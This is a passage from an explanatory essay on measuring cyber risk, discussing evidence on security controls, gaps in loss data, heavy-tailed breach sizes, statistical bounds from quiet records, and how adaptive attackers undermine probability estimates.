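Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six measures. The published estimates imply that, after the same adjustments, these firms were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to report an incident. If the six measures account for the whole difference, adopting them must reduce the probability of an incident by 5.8 / 15.4 ≈ 0.38, or about 38 percentage points. For large firms with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services, Gandal and colleagues estimate that the probability falls from 80% to 42%.

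The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The standard error gives a 95% interval from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Firms that implemented the guidance also had more security measures overall, and the calculation attributes the effect of all of them to the basic six. The researchers ran a second version using the total number of measures, in which moving from 13 to 18 cut the risk for similar firms from 81% to 58%. But this version divides the same 5.8-point difference by a different number, so it does not independently confirm the result.

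The outcome measure is also a problem, because "incidents" included failed attempts that the security team had to handle, and only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm. Vigilant firms may notice more attempts, which would make their defences look worse than they are. They may also train staff better or configure their systems more carefully, which would make the listed measures look more effective than they are. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, and they expect this to make their estimate too low. They do not allow for vigilance that protects firms in ways the survey did not measure.

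### Which controls work?

Woods and Seymour looked for patterns across eighteen studies, eleven of them from industry. They included only studies of real organisations facing real attackers, because other kinds of evidence can be badly misleading. For example, researchers testing Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security measures, sampled 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 could affect four hypothetical firms. The scheme's measures at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that firms would install updates on time, and real attackers do not choose flaws at random. Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. Woods and Seymour quote Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), which warns that a proof about a model guarantees something about a real system only if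 the connection between the two is equally rigorous.

The most effective measure across the studies was reducing the attack surface, for example by closing network services that a firm does not need. Installing updates quickly came second. Much of the evidence comes from insurance claims, which are useful because they normally involve a real loss. The insurance broker Marsh compared firms' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that hardened their systems, mostly by removing or locking down features they did not use, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The next best measure was tight control of administrator accounts, which made a claim 2.92 times less likely. The insurer Coalition found that firms using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim.

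Neither ratio proves that the measure prevented the claims. Marsh examined each measure separately, so well-run firms that adopted all of them would make each one look effective. Woods and Seymour give an example. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and does nothing to restore encrypted files, so the difference probably arises because firms that use it are better prepared in general.

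Findings about MFA also depend on what researchers count. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%, while Marsh found that it had the weakest link with claims of the eleven measures it tested (1.44). Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. A simpler possible explanation is that stolen accounts lead to only about 30% of claims. If so, even a perfect defence of accounts would prevent only that 30%, which is roughly the reduction Marsh found. Both figures could then be right, and a firm with MFA would still need to fix flaws like the one in the haulage company's remote-access software.

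The review concludes that how well a firm carries out a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. Questionnaires can miss this difference, since two firms can both truthfully tick "MFA" when one requires it for every login and the other only for three administrators. Vaccine trials avoid this problem because every patient gets the same dose. Still, the two top-ranked measures did well in several datasets, and there are good technical reasons to expect them to work. This evidence can help a company decide what to do first, even without a reliable figure for how many attacks it will avoid.

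### Ratings from outside

Rating companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard try to estimate a firm's security without asking it anything. They scan its internet-facing systems for signs such as open network ports and outdated software, and combine the results into a score. These scores have predictive value. In a study by BitSight and Marsh, the overall score was the best predictor of insurance claims between November 2018 and June 2021, followed by how quickly a firm updated its software. Individual network settings predict little by themselves, so the success of combined scores also supports Woods and Böhme's finding about multiple indicators.

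But a score can predict claims without measuring security. A large firm has more systems for a scanner to find flaws in, and it also attracts more attacks, so the score may predict claims partly because it reflects exposure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An insurer that only wants to know which customers will claim can perhaps ignore the distinction between prediction and measurement, but it matters to a manager, who needs to know whether the fixes that raise her score will also make an attack less likely to succeed.

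The published evidence for ratings has other weaknesses. Woods and Seymour note that industry studies do not go through normal academic peer review and often omit details of their methods, and that companies are unlikely to publish results showing that their own product fails. They also describe a searchlight effect, in which researchers mostly study whatever is easy to measure. Scans show little about internal monitoring or who has access to what, so there is much less evidence about those. Still, attackers also start with what they can see from the internet. A scan of the haulage company might well find the server with the unfixed flaw, but it would not show whether anyone would notice an intruder.

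## What can past losses say about rare, very large ones?

The haulage company cannot observe its own security, but it can look at what attacks have cost other companies. Even a perfect list of past losses would contain few very large ones, and the real lists have big gaps.

### What gets into the record

Many reporting laws cover only the exposure of personal data. *Modeling and management of cyber risk* (He, Jin and Li, 2024) reports that every US state has a breach notification law, and that most of these laws cover social security numbers, driving licences and credit cards. The EU and Australia have had notification rules since 2018. If a gang encrypted the haulage company's booking server without taking anyone's details, it could stop the company's lorries for a week, and most of the state laws would probably not require the company to tell anybody.

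Even when companies report breaches, the notifications are usually closed to researchers and the cost of each breach is usually unclear, according to *Cyber risk and cybersecurity* (Cremer, Sheehan and colleagues, 2022). The reviewers searched ten years of academic work that used cyber data and found 79 datasets in the 255 studies they selected. Most of the datasets exist to train and test software that detects intruders or malware, and far fewer record losses. Only eight of the studies dealt with the cost of data breaches. A further web search produced over a hundred results, but the reviewers included only 20 because the rest were of little significance or hard to verify.

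Each of the main loss databases that He and colleagues describe leaves something out. SAS OpRisk Global Data, available by subscription, lists losses in money but includes only those that became public. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit, publishes a free list of US data breaches that gives the number of personal records exposed but not the cost. NetDiligence and Advisen collect insurance claims, so their data don't cover companies without insurance.

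Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the records altogether. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, cite surveys of security professionals that put the unreported share between 60% and 89%, but they warn that the surveys were informal and that nobody can confirm the figures. The haulage company's analyst found eleven successful attacks in 200 company-years, or 5.5% a year. If her records missed 60% of attacks, the true rate would be about 14% a year, and if they missed 89%, it would be 50%. Her 95% interval of 3% to 10% contains neither rate, because it accounts for sampling error but not for unreported attacks.

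Large breaches are probably harder to hide than small ones, since more customers notice and more journalists ask questions. If so, most unreported breaches are small, and an analyst who relies on reported ones will underestimate how often attacks succeed and overestimate what a typical one costs. Edwards and his co-authors, however, see no obvious reason why unreported breaches should differ in size from reported ones.

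### How a few answers dominate a survey

Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything, but Florêncio and Herley (2011) showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that a national estimate based on a survey can depend on the answers of one or two people. If 1,000 people answer a survey that represents a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

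In its 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers as "not identity theft" and "inconsistent with the record". Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling the total. Mistakes and exaggerations like these do not cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero.

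The problem is worse when few people are victims. If 2% of the 1,000 people are victims, the estimate of the average loss depends on only 20 answers. If losses are as unequal as household wealth in the United States, one of those 20 people will account for about half of the total. Some cybercrime losses are more unequal than that. In complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, the median loss was $575 and the mean was $5,580.

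Surveys can also get the number of victims wrong. If half of all victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, crime will look about five times as common as it is. Florêncio and Herley suspect this bias in a 2007 survey of phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The survey's estimate of the share of people who fell victim was ten times higher than estimates from other kinds of data. Estimates of total losses also vary widely. The Federal Trade Commission's estimates for identity theft went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Over about two years, public statements on the cost of cybercrime ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion, although they did not all refer to the same thing.

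Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should place any faith in these surveys. Their examples are mostly consumer surveys from the 2000s, so their conclusion may not apply to later surveys of firms, such as the German one in the previous section. But the arithmetic applies to any survey that scales up an average of rare, unequal losses. The US Federal Reserve deals with this problem in its survey of household wealth by drawing a second sample of 438 very rich households. A cyber survey could include additional large firms, but it could not identify in advance which firms had suffered large losses. It could at least publish the median alongside the mean to show how much the result depends on a few answers.

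### Heavy tails

Honest answers would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the losses themselves. A loss distribution has a heavy tail if a few very large events make up much of the total. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), one of several studies that find this pattern, reports that extreme losses are more likely than under an exponential distribution, a common model in which large values quickly become very rare.

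The simplest model of a heavy tail is the power law. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

(m/x)^a

where the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 1, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

To find the mean, note that every loss includes the first m dollars, and that each further dollar is lost only if the loss gets that far. The mean is therefore m plus the sum of all those chances:

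m + ∫ (m/x)^a dx = m + m/(a − 1) = am/(a − 1)

with the integral running from m upwards without limit. The formula works only if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the chances shrink so slowly that their sum grows forever, and the mean is infinite.

Close to 1, the mean changes very quickly. Moving a from 1.2 to 1.1 raises it from 6m to 11m. If m is $100,000, the two cases compare as follows:

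| | a = 1.2 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $178,000 | $188,000 |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $10 million | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of all losses from the largest 1% of events | 46% | 66% |
| Mean loss | $600,000 | $1.1 million |

An analyst looking at a few dozen losses would see almost no difference between these two cases. The typical losses are nearly the same, and in both cases she would expect well over a hundred losses before one exceeded $10 million. But an insurer that set its premiums for the first case when the second was true would collect little more than half of what it needed to pay claims.

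An analyst would need about 1,000 losses to have an 80% chance of telling the two exponents apart. At 0.2 events a year, the haulage company would take 5,000 years to record that many. Suppose it recorded twenty losses in a century and estimated a at 1.2. The 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8, so the mean loss could be anything from 2.3 times the minimum loss to infinity. This problem is more extreme than the one with sigma in the FAIR example, because a lognormal distribution has a finite mean whatever its sigma, but a power law may not have one.

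### What a quiet record rules out

Most companies have no large losses to fit a curve to, only a run of years without one. A short calculation shows how little such a run can prove. If the chance of a large loss is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. An unlucky-looking p is still believable as long as the quiet record would not have been too much of a fluke, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest believable p then satisfies

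(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Twenty years without a large loss are therefore consistent with a yearly chance as high as about 15% (13.9% without the approximation), or roughly one large loss every seven years. The company cannot rule out 15% from its own history, but that does not make 15% likely. To lower the bound below 1%, the company would need 300 years without a large loss. The rule holds for any series of independent trials, including tests of an AI model that find no failure.

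Pooling records from many companies helps, but it may still leave the chance of a very large loss uncertain. Suppose none of the eleven attacks in the analyst's 200 company-years of data, from forty companies over five years, cost more than $10 million. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5% a year, on the chance of a loss that large. If 5.5% of companies are attacked each year, the two lognormal curves from the FAIR example put that chance at about 0.06% with a sigma of 1 and 0.7% with a sigma of 2. Both are below the bound, so the analyst still could not tell which curve was right.

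The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Edwards and his co-authors found that the number of US breaches announced per day varied far more than it would if breaches occurred independently at a constant rate. They suggest that rates may differ between attackers and between targets, or that companies may save bad news for Fridays and the days before holidays. If attacks themselves come in clusters, or one flaw in shared software exposes all forty haulage companies together, the 200 company-years contain less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

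### Two studies of stolen records

Researchers studying larger collections of incidents appear to have reached conflicting conclusions about the shape of the tail. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and losses of personal records, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. They measured each incident by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, incident sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. Because this exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite if nothing limits the size of a breach.

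The size of a breach does have a limit, since there are only so many people with records to steal. But that limit then largely determines the average. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of 70,000, the average breach would expose about 1.9 million identities if no breach could exceed 100 million, and about 4 million if the limit were a billion. In practice, as Maillart and Sornette explain, the average from any real list keeps jumping as the list grows, because the largest few incidents always have a large effect on it.

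The same exponent implies that the total number of stolen identities grows more than proportionally with time, even if breaches occur at a steady rate and their typical size stays the same. This is because a longer period gives more opportunities for an enormous breach. By Maillart and Sornette's formula, doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7. People who watch only the running total will therefore think security is getting worse even if it isn't.

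Edwards and colleagues tested whether data breaches were getting larger or more frequent. They took 2,253 breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list, covering the ten years to September 2015, fitted models in which size and frequency could change over time, and found that neither had increased. They concluded that a heavy tail could explain the alarming headlines without any worsening trend. They also compared over 20 types of distribution and found that only the lognormal fitted the sizes of all breaches acceptably.

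The two studies mostly agree on trends. Maillart and Sornette found that the number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006, then levelled off. The Clearinghouse list begins in 2005, so it covers little of the growth. Many US states introduced breach notification laws around that time, so companies may have been reporting more breaches without suffering more. Both studies also found that the distribution of breach sizes stayed stable while attackers' methods changed. This stability makes past breaches more useful for learning about future ones, and it is evidence against the view that everything about cyber risk keeps changing.

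The two studies disagree about the tail, since a lognormal has a finite mean and Maillart and Sornette's power law does not. But they fitted different parts of the data. Maillart and Sornette used only breaches above 70,000 identities, partly because they believed the list omitted a huge number of small thefts. Edwards and his co-authors fitted one curve to breaches of all sizes, so the many small and medium ones mostly determined which curve fitted best. Edwards and his co-authors acknowledge that their largest breaches deviate from it. Maillart and Sornette compared their power law with a stretched exponential, not with a lognormal. So neither study refutes the other's curve where that curve fits best. The fit above 70,000 is more relevant to very large breaches, although it rests on fewer incidents.

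Later events favoured the heavier tail. In Maillart and Sornette's data, the largest breach was at the retail group TJX, with more than 90 million identities. By 2015, the largest in the Clearinghouse list was the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems. Then Yahoo disclosed a breach that, by its final count in 2017, had affected about three billion accounts, 23 times as many. It had happened in 2013, within the decade that Edwards and his co-authors studied, but was missing from the list because Yahoo had not yet announced it. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.7, about one in nine breaches larger than Heartland's would be at least as large as Yahoo's. One breach cannot settle the shape of a distribution, but this one shows that the largest breach on record can be a very poor estimate of the upper limit.

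### From records to money

A company needs to know what a breach would cost, but the number of stolen records is a poor guide. Edwards and colleagues used their model to forecast the total cost of US breaches over the following three years, with two formulas for converting records into dollars. The results ranged from $4 billion to $179 billion. This 45-fold difference came from the formulas, so better data on the size of breaches would not reduce it.

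Converting records to money can even change an infinite mean into a finite one. Part of the cost of a breach, such as hiring investigators and lawyers, does not double when the number of records doubles. Suppose the cost grows only with the square root of the number of records, so that a breach 100 times larger costs 10 times as much. An exponent of 0.7 for records then becomes 1.4 for money, and the mean cost is 3.5 times the minimum. Nobody has shown that costs follow a square root, but the example shows how researchers studying records and researchers studying money can reach opposite conclusions about whether the mean is finite, and both be right.

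Losses measured in money still show a heavy tail. The research firm Cyentia Institute collected very costly incidents for its *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020). The median loss was $47 million, just over a quarter of the incidents cost more than $100 million, and five cost at least $1 billion. If these losses followed a power law, the median and the share above $100 million would imply an exponent of about 0.9. Two points are far too few to establish a power law, and Cyentia chose the incidents because they were extreme. But the figures do make it hard to dismiss the heavy tail as a peculiarity of counting records.

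Woods and Böhme nevertheless conclude from their review that cyber losses are not exceptional, in typical or extreme cases. They also found that stock market reactions to cyber incidents have become less negative over time. Cyber losses can be unexceptional and still have heavy tails, because many ordinary risks have them. Maillart and Sornette compare their result with the sizes of earthquakes and other natural disasters. If insurers and engineers can work with earthquake risk, a heavy tail alone is not a reason to call cyber risk unmeasurable.

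Comparisons with natural disasters can also be too reassuring. The Loop's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* argues that forecasts of cyber catastrophe are alarmist, noting that two attacks by states in 2017 together cost $16.7 billion, roughly 20% of the economic impact of Hurricane Ida in 2021. This is good evidence that past cyberattacks have done less damage than people feared, but weaker evidence about the worst that could happen, because the record of such attacks is short. If large losses occur independently and at a steady rate, there is an even chance that the largest loss of the next twenty years will exceed the largest of the last twenty, and with a heavy tail it could be several times bigger.

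The rate may also change over time. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* describes both the frequency and the size of losses as varying greatly over time, while Woods and Böhme call the supposed rise in the frequency of breaches contested. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of data. Both studies of stolen records end before 2016 and leave out incidents without a count of records, so they exclude ransomware attacks that only stop a business from working. Their findings could be correct for stolen identities and still not apply to the haulage company's main worry. Cremer and colleagues cite cyber insurance figures in which the average loss rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $359,000 in 2020, but the average alone doesn't show whether attacks had become more damaging or a handful of companies had very large losses.

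### Why one company's tail is shorter

All these lists mix companies of very different sizes, which accounts for some of the tail. *The drivers of cyber risk*, which draws on more than 100,000 incidents, reports higher costs at larger firms. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of the largest breaches grows slightly faster than the size of the organisation, so one with twice as many employees as another can expect its worst breach to be about 2.5 times as large. The haulage company does not hold three billion accounts, so an analyst who applied the pooled curve to it without adjustment would overestimate its risk.

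Its owners also cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that is $20 million, and the minimum loss is $100,000. Without a limit, the mean loss was $600,000 for an exponent of 1.2 and $1.1 million for 1.1. With the limit, the means are about $430,000 and $510,000. Even an exponent of 0.7, which would make the mean infinite without the limit, gives about $1.4 million. The owners can therefore make a reasonable estimate of their own average loss per attack without settling how heavy the tail is, provided they know roughly how often attacks succeed. If the company goes bankrupt, its customers and lenders bear the remaining losses. An insurer or a government that has to consider thousands of companies at once does not have such a low limit on its losses.

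## What happens to a probability when the attacker reacts to it?

Flood engineers can work with rare, very large losses partly because storms don't react to flood walls. If a town raises its wall by a metre, engineers can use past water levels to count the floods that the higher wall would have stopped. But a burglar who sees a stronger front door may climb through a window or go next door instead, so past break-ins are a poor guide to what the new door will achieve.

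Jackson and Templeman (2016), in *The Third Offset and a Fifth Domain?*, draw a similar contrast with submarines. The US Navy started a programme to keep seawater out of its submarines after the USS Thresher sank in 1963. Water still behaves as it did then, while attackers learn and change their methods.

### What the risk formula leaves out

Several methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorists use the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds (as in FAIR), and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox, who also wrote the critique of risk matrices, criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008).

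One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose staff watch the haulage company's server on half of all nights. An attack never succeeds while they are watching and succeeds 80% of the time on other nights, so an analyst puts the server's average vulnerability at 40%. With ten attacks a year, she expects four to succeed. But if the attackers wait for nights when nobody is watching, eight will succeed on average. She would rate a second server with a constant vulnerability of 60% as more vulnerable, but it would be safer against these attackers because only six of their ten attacks would succeed on average.

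Cox also objects that the scores of separate targets do not add up to their combined risk. For example, if two electricity substations back each other up, losing only one does no harm, so each scores zero, but losing both causes a blackout. More broadly, he argues that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of trying to estimate the probability of an attack directly.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops this complaint with a series of examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. In another example, the attacker doesn't know which attack will work, so he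 tries whichever one the defender's experts think most likely to succeed. Their ranking then always predicts his choice correctly, and would do so even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Those examples require an attacker who can see the defender's analysis, but Brown and Cox also show that a secret analysis can mislead. Suppose an attacker can attack one of two ports. Both sides believe that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at the north port and 60% at the south port. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or split it between them, which would cut deaths at either port to 200,000.

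The attacker cares only about succeeding, so the obvious forecast is that he will attack the south port, and the defender should spend everything there. But he may do some research before he decides. If he can find out whether the southern attack would work, there is a 60% chance that he will learn it would and go ahead. There is a 40% chance that he will learn it would fail and attack the north port instead. The expected deaths below follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

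| What the attacker can find out | Chance he attacks north / south | Expected deaths if the defender protects only the south | Expected deaths if the defender divides the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% / 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the southern attack would work | 40% / 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would work | 30% / 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, there is a 28% chance that neither attack would work, in which case the attacker does not attack. A defender who does not know which row applies has no single correct probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here means dividing the budget. However, dividing the budget doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can find out nothing.

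Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox criticised, had argued that every probability, whether of terrorism or earthquakes, depends on what the analyst knows. Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists know. That is true, but the defender of the ports can still work out the 60% and 40% without knowing what the attacker will discover, because she only needs to know what he can research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this, so their argument rules out only probabilities that ignore the attacker's decision.

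It is unclear whether anyone can model attackers well. Brown and Cox cite a review of a US military system for forecasting international crises. Simple models that relied on the recent past came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy, but a model that only repeats the past will miss the start and end of every conflict. A security forecast that repeats last year's attacks could similarly score well on average but fail in the year when the attackers change.

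### One attack a year

A defender can cause such a change herself. Suppose an attacker targets a company once a year. He can attack system A, which is worth 10 to him, or system B, which is worth 6. If he succeeds, the company loses what he gains. An attack on either system succeeds half the time, so he can expect 5 from A and 3 from B, and he always chooses A. After twenty years, the company has recorded twenty attacks on A and none on B.

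The company then improves its defences at A, so that only 20% of attacks there succeed. Based on the record, its expected annual loss should fall from 5 to 2. But the attacker can now expect to gain only 2 from A and still 3 from B, so he moves to B and the loss falls only to 3.

By the rule of three, twenty years without an attack on B put the yearly chance of one below about 15%. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, but the company changed them, and the chance is now 100%. The record was accurate, and a longer one would not have helped.

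If A and B belong to different companies, the forecast is too high rather than too low for the company that improved its defences. A's owner expected to lose 2 a year after the improvement but loses nothing, while B's owner goes from losing nothing to losing 3. This is a problem for trials of security products, because a researcher comparing the two companies would find that the protected one loses 3 less, even though the total loss fell by only 2 because some of the harm moved to B.

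### Game theory and adversarial risk analysis

Cox proposes instead working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the smallest loss. In the example, once the success rate at A falls to 30%, attacking either system is worth 3 to the attacker. Lowering the rate at A further, to 20%, does not help the company. If protection costs the same for both systems, the company should move some of it to B, bringing the success rates to about 26% at A and 44% at B. Its expected loss would then be about 2.6, whichever system the attacker chose.

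This calculation assumes that the attacker can see the defences. If he cannot, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the company can protect one system at a time, lowering the success rate of an attack there to 20%, and can secretly switch between them. In equilibrium, it chooses at random, protecting A 79% of the time. The attacker targets A only 37.5% of the time, even though A is worth more, because he expects to find it protected. The analyst can now calculate the probability of an attack instead of guessing it.

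She does have to supply both sides' goals and their beliefs about each attack's chance of success and its consequences. The standard theory also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows these facts about the other, knows that the other knows, and so on. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) object that attackers hide such information. They add that real people do not calculate perfectly, that some games have several equilibria and no clear way to choose between them, and that assuming a ruthless opponent leads to expensive defences. They admit that none of these objections is decisive.

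Their own method, adversarial risk analysis, does not assume common knowledge. The analyst takes the defender's side and describes her uncertainty about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources with probability distributions. A computer draws thousands of possible attackers from these distributions and finds the best attack for each. If 30% of them would choose B, the analyst gives an attack on B a 30% probability. She may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions, such as whether he looks for an equilibrium or follows a simple habit.

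Suppose the analyst in the two-system example knows that the attacker values A at 10 but thinks he could value B at anything from 0 to 8, with every value equally likely. After the company improves A, the attacker will move to B if he values it at more than 4. The chance of that is 50%, so the expected loss is 2.5. A colleague who thinks the attacker values B at between 3 and 7 would put the chance at 75% and the expected loss at 2.75. Twenty years of earlier attacks on A cannot settle their disagreement, because any attacker who valued B at less than 10 would have attacked A every time. Banks and colleagues say that the probability of each of the opponent's actions is the hardest input to obtain, and in this example it comes almost entirely from the analyst's judgement.

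The work also grows with the number of attackers. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. They modelled one attacker, a competitor who might flood the company's website with traffic to win over its customers. They treated viruses as random events, like fires, because most viruses spread without anyone choosing the victim. This was reasonable, but it meant they modelled the decisions of only one known opponent. The haulage company may face dozens of gangs that it cannot name, and its analyst could not describe each gang's goals and beliefs.

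She could look for measures that help against any attack. Brown and Cox recommend spending on resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack or recover quickly afterwards. Suppose good backups reduce the loss from a successful attack by 40% at both systems, and the attacker's gains fall by the same proportion. He still prefers A, so the company's expected loss falls from 5 to 3, as she would predict from the record. Attackers have less reason to switch targets when a measure protects every target equally.

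### Metrics that people learn to beat

Attackers can also adapt to the numbers that defenders use to detect them. *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), in the magazine *Analytics*, gives an example from medical insurance, where insurers look for fraud by searching for unusual claims. Some providers whose claims never fail a check, and vary less than those of other providers, may be billing for treatment they never gave. A simple search for odd claims would make them look the most trustworthy. Investigators can respond by looking for claims that are suspiciously normal, or for combinations that make no sense, such as a hospital bill for surgery without a surgeon's bill.

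Managers can make a metric misleading by rewarding staff for improving it, even if attackers don't react. According to Oltramari and Kott, risk scores are often simple counts of things such as vulnerabilities and missing updates. Suppose the haulage company has 100 unfixed flaws and offers its IT manager a bonus for reducing the number. He fixes 90 on the office computers in a week but leaves the one on the booking server, because fixing it would stop bookings for a day. The count falls by 90%, but the gangs can still use the flaw on the booking server, which is their best route into the company.

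Before the bonus, the count may have been a useful indicator, because teams that fixed many flaws were probably careful in other ways. The bonus weakens that connection by giving the manager a reason to lower the count in whatever way takes the least effort. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Risk estimates have the same weakness when money depends on them. Brown and Cox claim that organisations competing for US homeland security funds often had junior staff make up the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence, though they give no figures for how common this was. The article in *Analytics* cites surveys by Hubbard and Seiersen suggesting that many managers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving their decisions, then never check the forecasts.

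### Attackers who avoid work

Many real attackers are much slower than the ones described so far, who notice every change and respond immediately. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that criminals who attack computers in bulk avoid developing new tools while the old ones still make money. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is expensive to develop but cheap to reuse. The income from it falls slowly because many computer owners take months to install updates.

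In their model, an attacker adds an exploit only when the extra computers it would reach are worth the cost of developing it. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches almost no extra computers, so he should rarely develop one. The two-system example works the same way if changing targets costs money. The attacker gains 1 a year by moving from A to B. If learning to attack B costs 4 and he expects to profit from it for only three years, he will stay with A, and the forecast of 2 from the record will be right.

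Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attacks that the antivirus company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They compiled over two million records, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on a similar computer. For every type of software, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs involved the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015) had earlier reported in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

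The prediction about second exploits did less well. It held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were unclear. In Internet Explorer, attackers used second exploits more often than the model predicted, because of a single pair of flaws. The published code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. This exception fits the model, and it suggests that attackers would change faster if exploits became easier to make. AI systems that write exploits could have that effect.

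Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the slow pace, such as a shortage of people who can develop exploits. Their data are also old, collected in 2013. They cite research from that period in which attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws, or 0.2%. Empirical Security's recent monthly count is nearly 4%. The two counts come from different sensors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attackers now use a wider range of flaws. The study tracks attackers' tools and does not measure victims' losses, which can change even when the tools do not.

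Still, slow change makes totals easier to forecast than individual attacks, and EPSS is further evidence that attackers are partly predictable at scale. Suppose 10,000 haulage companies each have a 5.5% chance of a successful attack this year. Nobody can say which ones will be victims, but if the attacks are independent, there is a 95% chance that the total will be between about 505 and 595. The attacks may not be independent, though. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers mostly get their exploits from a shared pool, so many of them could switch to a better one at about the same time.

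Analysts can revise their estimates when that happens. Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, say their model is easy to update when a new threat emerges. Updating works if the threat lasts longer than it takes to notice and measure it, as an exploit that stays in use for two years probably would. A large organisation may also see enough incidents to notice a change quickly. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analysed 60,767 incidents at one US organisation over about six years, or more than 800 a month. The haulage company might learn of a new threat only when it suffers a loss itself.

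### When past rates are a fair guide

If one haulage company fixes its server, mass attackers will not change their methods, because that server is one of millions they could attack. The company can therefore treat them much like a storm and use past attack rates to estimate what the fix is worth. A government that made every company install the same fix could not rely on those rates, because the attackers would lose so many victims that a new exploit might be worth its cost.

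Past rates are least useful against attackers who want something from a particular victim. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialist groups that study a few valuable targets and design attacks for them. Allodi and Massacci say such groups are hard to model because their motives and targets are unpredictable and there is little data to test a model against. Some ordinary criminals also adapt quickly, including those who attack chip-and-PIN cards. A defence contractor would do better to follow Brown and Cox and prepare for several possible attacks than to rely on one probability. If the haulage company wins a contract to carry military equipment, it may attract specialist groups too, and its records will contain nothing about them.

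## Do insurers' prices show that cyber risk can be measured?

Insurers agree to cover companies' cyber losses in exchange for a fixed yearly premium, and an insurer that keeps charging too little will eventually go bankrupt. Insurers worldwide collected nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, according to a Munich Re report that Dyson (2026) cites, and the business has been profitable. This appears to prove the sceptics wrong, because insurers could hardly make money for years from a risk that nobody can measure.

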